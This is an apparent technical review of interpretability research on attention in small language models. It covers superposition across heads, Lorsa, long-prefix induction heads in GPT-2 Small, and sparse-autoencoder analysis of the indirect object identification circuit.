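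A head that clearly has several roles may still be easier to understand than a polysemantic neuron. A neuron can write in only one direction, so if it responds to both citations and Korean text, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two, which is superposition by definition. A head in GPT-2 Small outputs 64 numbers and can write each of its roles in a different direction, so later layers can distinguish them without other heads. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. The 90% estimate is therefore not evidence that heads share their roles with one another, and an SAE may be able to separate a head's roles simply because they point in different directions.

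### Behaviours that span several heads

The original work's most detailed evidence on whether, conversely, one behaviour can span several heads comes from the GELU-2L feature for questions that begin with "Which". Over 10 million tokens, three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the feature's direct feature attribution. Most of the information came from earlier "Which" tokens, which contributed over 95% for activations above 2.

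The main contributing heads all moved information from "Which", but their attention patterns differed slightly. In one text with two "Which" questions, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent "Which", while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. The team could not tell whether this was attention superposition or the sum of slightly different features from different heads.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon on a larger scale with multitoken transcoders. A multitoken transcoder detects features at source tokens, moves each feature to later tokens using that feature's own mix of the layer's attention patterns, and predicts the layer's output from the result. In an 18-layer model, they compared the ordinary version, in which a feature can draw on several heads, with one that tied each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as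 many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues called this a moderate update towards attention superposition, and described their results as preliminary. It is good evidence that a description combining heads is more economical, but several heads that do similar things and whose outputs simply add up could give the same advantage. Combining layers also helped. One SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate ones, so even a whole layer may be too small a unit for some behaviours.

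*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* gives a rough idea of how common it might be for one function to be spread across several heads. Its method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains a replacement for each attention layer, made up of many small heads that can each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace a layer's 12 original heads, and 64 are active on each token. The researchers then counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each small head. About half of the small heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. By this count, about half span several original heads, while the paper's main text gives a quarter. The share seems to depend on the threshold used.

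Some of these units are not superposition in the strict sense. For example, one that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, each of which is recognisably an induction head by itself. Lorsa improves on attention-output SAEs by modelling where each unit attends as well as what it writes. Its developers have since added Lorsa units to circuit tracing for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users see which features make a unit attend from one token to another.

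For Luger and colleagues, a convincing case would be a behaviour that is hard to make out in any single head but clear across several together. As of 4 May 2026, they knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published the next day, describes attention components that span several heads of a 67-million-parameter model. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, names two such behaviours, attending to the previous token and routing information at syntactic boundaries. The first is a weak candidate because single heads, such as 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, can do it quite plainly. The second is more promising, but it would meet Luger and colleagues' test only if none of the heads involved shows the behaviour clearly alone.

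## Did the features explain anything that studying heads had missed?

Kissane and colleagues used features to study two questions about GPT-2 Small that work on heads had left open. Each time, the features suggested an answer, and the team then tested it with experiments that didn't use SAEs. The test results therefore hold even if the features turn out to be poor units of analysis.

### Why layer 5 has two induction heads

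Olsson, Elhage and colleagues observed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that language models have more induction heads than they seem to need. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5 alone, 5.1 and 5.5. Larger models have the same apparent surplus. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, score 0.3 or more on a standard test for induction.

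Both heads' top SAE features fire on induction, but they differ in how much text has to match. For example, each head has a feature that predicts a hyphen. In the text that activates 5.5's feature most strongly, one token matches the earlier passage, while in the text for 5.1's feature, four tokens in a row match. Judging by its top features, 5.1 appears to specialise in long-prefix induction, which needs at least two matching tokens. It would make sense for a model to treat longer matches differently, since a single match on a word as common as "the" is weak evidence of what comes next.

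To test this, the team built random texts in which a prefix of a chosen length repeats, and measured each head's induction score, its average attention to the token that followed the prefix the first time. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with a one-token prefix and over 0.7 with longer ones. Head 5.5 started at about 0.7 and rose only a little. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct prediction also jumped once two or more tokens matched, while 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

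The team also took long-prefix matches from real training text and replaced one token with a random one, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but 5.5 still scored 0.43. Both heads received the same altered text, so the strangeness of the random token can't explain why 5.1's score fell to nearly zero.

The usual test for induction heads, which runs the model on a random sequence followed by a copy of itself, would not have revealed the difference. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), for instance, used sequences of 100 tokens. From the second token of the copy onwards, at least the last two tokens match the original sequence, so a long-prefix head passes almost as easily as an ordinary one.

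However, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2023) had already found long-prefix induction without SAEs, in both induction heads of a two-layer model. Kissane and Krzyzanowski didn't know of that paper when they examined the features. They added evidence that two heads in the same layer can divide the work between them.

They also saw signs of both types in GPT-2 Medium, but nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests on a larger model. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied an induction feature in GPT-2 Small that predicts the "M" in a second "WebM", and traced it mainly to head 5.1. In their text, "in" comes before "Web" both times, which fits a long-prefix head, but they did not vary the length of the matching prefix. Even if the split is general, having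 two types would only partly explain why a model has as many as 30 induction heads.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The other question comes from one of the best-studied circuits in any language model. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence such as "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), a later study of the task, reports an average of about 3.3. At that value, the model assigns the correct name about 27 times the probability of the other.

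Wang and colleagues worked out which heads do this and roughly how. The table shows how their account works on the example and lists only the main heads of each kind.

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token: 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token: 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "and", the token after the first "John", and signal a repeat |
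| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Bring these signals over from the second "John" |
| Name mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover: 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Push against the name movers |

Head 5.1 is not among the induction heads in this circuit, which the long-prefix result would predict. The first "John" follows "After" and the second follows a comma, so the match is only one token long.

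The S-inhibition heads use two signals to steer the name movers towards "Mary". The token signal conveys which name occurs twice, and the positional signal conveys something about where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues showed that the positional signal matters but could not tell whether it encodes, for example, the first John's place in the sentence or the distance between the two Johns. They listed the question among the "most interesting future directions". Arthur Conmy co-wrote both their paper and the SAE paper that investigated the question.

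### Three features and the word "and"

Kissane and colleagues used the SAE for layer 5, which contains head 5.5. They deleted the SAE's features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features fired at that position in at least one of 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when deleted. Deleting the error term had a comparatively minor effect.

All three features fire on repeated tokens, but which ones matter depends on the order of the names. Two matter in prompts like the example, where the repeated name first appears before "and". The third matters when the repeated name first appears after "and", as in "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave". The same three features stood out when the team changed only what reached the S-inhibition heads' value vectors, which suggests that those heads use the features, as the circuit requires.

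The deletions matter because a feature can track a behaviour closely without causing it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for residual stream features that distinguish GPT-2 Small's failures on IOI from its successes. The best one fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 "keys" prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255. Deleting the feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature didn't cause the failures. Their scoring counts any word other than the right name as a failure, so some of these failures may be continuations like "the keys to the house" rather than wrong names.

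The two features for a name before "and" look much like the "board" feature in GELU-2L. When a token that came before "and" is repeated, induction predicts "and" as the next token. In the example, head 5.5 attends to the "and" after the first "John". On this reading, part of the mysterious signal is an ordinary induction feature that the model also uses for a second purpose. The feature for a name after "and" is harder to explain this way. In "Mary and John went", head 5.5 attends to "went", so information about "and" must already have reached "went" from two tokens back.

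All three features come mainly from head 5.5, and they reveal two different signals. Someone studying only the head's attention pattern would have had little reason to suspect this, because the pattern looks like induction in both orders.

### Is it really the word "and"?

From these features, the team hypothesized that the positional signal is "solely determined" by whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, they ran the model on an altered prompt, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and put them into a run on the original prompt. If the altered prompt carries the same signal, the model should still predict the right name.

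In one version, they replaced every name with a random one and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed the names' absolute positions and the distance between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting the two layers' outputs to zero.

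This result rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal in these layers. It does not show that "and" matters, because the changes also kept the names in the same order. The layers could simply be signalling "this was the first name" or "this was the second name". So the team ran another version that changed only one word, replacing "and" with "alongside". The model then kept just 43% of its logit difference, even though the order of the names was the same. They repeated the test with five other substitutes:

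| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

(The 43% and 44% for "alongside" are the same result, 0.436, rounded differently.)

Order alone can't be the whole signal, because every substitute for "and" preserves it and still does damage. But the damage varies too much between substitutes for the signal to be "solely determined" by a particular token. "Plus", which joins two names much as "and" does, keeps more than twice as much as "including", which doesn't join them. The signal may therefore be about which side of a joining word the name was on, with "and" by far the most common such word. Features in other layers also suggest this. A layer 3 feature that mattered for the task fires on repeated tokens whose earlier copy almost always follows "and" or "or", and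 its top examples include an ampersand.

The percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, phrases like "John including Mary went to the store" are odd enough to disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to position. Second, zero is a lenient baseline here too, because almost any output from a similar sentence should be better than none. Some of the 29% to 68% may come from the general signal that a name has occurred twice, which doesn't depend on "and". A more informative baseline would use prompts with the names in the opposite order around "and", which should push the model towards the wrong name if the hypothesis is right.

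### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The team also followed the signal to the end of the sentence along a single path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover head 9.9. They wanted to know how much the information that 8.6 brings to the final "to" makes 9.9 attend to the second name in the sentence. Leaving out rescaling, the path's contribution to the attention score is

$$s = \mathbf{x}_{\text{attn}}\; W_{OV}^{8.6}\; W_{QK}^{9.9}\; \mathbf{x}_{\text{resid}}^{\top}$$

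Here $\mathbf{x}_{\text{attn}}$ is layer 5's attention output at the repeated name, and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{resid}}$ is the residual stream at the second name. The matrix $W_{OV}^{8.6}$ converts what head 8.6 reads into what it writes, and $W_{QK}^{9.9}$ compares the result with $\mathbf{x}_{\text{resid}}$ to score the second name as a target of attention. Both activations are sums of SAE features plus an error, so multiplying out the formula gives one number for each pair of features.

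Eight pairs of features had most of the effect. Each pair combines one of four layer 5 features, which fire on repeated tokens that first appeared before or after "and", with one of two residual stream features that fire on names after "and". In the example, the second "John" activates the layer 5 features for a token that first appeared before "and". Head 8.6 carries this information to the final "to", where it makes head 9.9 attend more to the name after "and", "Mary", and copy it. If the sentence begins "Mary and John", the name after "and" is the wrong answer, and the features for a token that first appeared after "and" make 9.9 attend to it less.

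The name "S-inhibition" therefore describes only half of what head 8.6 does. The head suppresses the repeated subject in one order and boosts the correct answer in the other. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference.

Over 100 prompts, the eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these scores, and all terms involving an SAE error explained about 15%. The pairs give a compact description of one path through one S-inhibition head and one name mover, but these figures don't measure how much of the model's final answer depends on that path.

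### Has anyone else found the signal?

Ge and colleagues found features related to "and" at about the same time, using SAEs and a different circuit-tracing method. They also found that the model processes the two orders differently. A feature for the name after "and" helps the name movers find their target in one order but not in the other. Kissane and colleagues also credit Keith Wynroe with related, independent observations. Their own work differs in its experiments on altered prompts.

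The closest later study doesn't settle this question. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into simple components and looked for the IOI circuit among them. They recovered a route from heads 3.0 and 5.5 through 8.6 to 9.6. When they removed one pair of components from head 8.6's query and key weights, the head's attention to the repeated name largely disappeared. These results support the overall circuit using a method that starts from weights instead of activations.

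But they report no component for a name's position relative to "and". The ones they found in head 5.5 are broader, such as "token following a name". They also used only one prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so they could not compare the two orders. Several of the important components in that prompt concern gender. Some promote female names or pronouns, which would help the model choose between Mary and John but not between two women.

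### Where the SAEs lose the task

The team could analyse layer 5 because its SAE preserves the information the model uses for IOI. When they replaced each layer's attention output with its SAE reconstruction, the average logit difference stayed roughly the same for layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8.

The SAEs for the later layers raised it, but they also changed the model's overall predictions a good deal, so the team concluded that they were probably breaking something. One possible reason is that these SAEs miss features of the negative name movers, which make the model less likely to predict the correct name, but the team did not test this.

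The study has no complete circuit made of features because the S-inhibition and name mover heads are all in layers 7 to 10, apart from one negative name mover in layer 11, and the SAEs for those layers are not reliable enough on this task. The analysis of heads 8.6 and 9.9 avoided this problem by using the heads' weights directly, with SAEs only at the two ends of the path.

Someone looking only at the general quality scores could easily miss these failures. Layer 0's SAE has the best loss recovered of all 12 and still damages IOI. The team guesses that the later layers need a separate feature for each name. Any one name is rare in ordinary text, so an SAE gets few chances to learn it.

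### How do SAEs compare with features built for the task?

Makelov and colleagues measured SAEs against a dictionary that they built from knowledge of the task. They described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. To get the feature for "the correct name is Mary", for example, they averaged an activation over all prompts where that is true and subtracted the average over all prompts. An activation $\mathbf{a}$ is then approximately

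$$\mathbf{a} \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{correct}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{repeated}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the overall average and each $\mathbf{u}$ is the feature for one attribute. These three features were enough to preserve the model's performance on the task, and the researchers could change one attribute while mostly leaving the others alone.

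The success of a simple two-way attribute for order is consistent with the finding that exact positions matter little. But it isn't evidence for the role of "and" in particular, because the second name is also the name after "and" when the names always appear in the same kind of phrase.

Ordinary SAEs preserved the model's performance on the task well when trained on IOI prompts, but not when trained on OpenWebText. To test control, the researchers removed one SAE feature from an activation and added another, then checked whether the model's prediction changed as it should. Ordinary SAEs were much worse at this than the purpose-built dictionary. Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, were competitive with it. An earlier workshop paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), likewise found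 that TopK SAEs could almost match the purpose-built dictionary. An SAE with its directions frozen at random values did significantly worse than a trained one, so training had found directions useful for the task.

That is encouraging for SAEs in general, but less so for Kissane and colleagues' SAEs, which are ordinary ones trained on OpenWebText. The comparison is indirect, since Makelov and colleagues worked with individual parts of the circuit rather than whole attention layers. The SAEs that did best at control were also trained on IOI prompts, which requires a researcher to know in advance which task to study.
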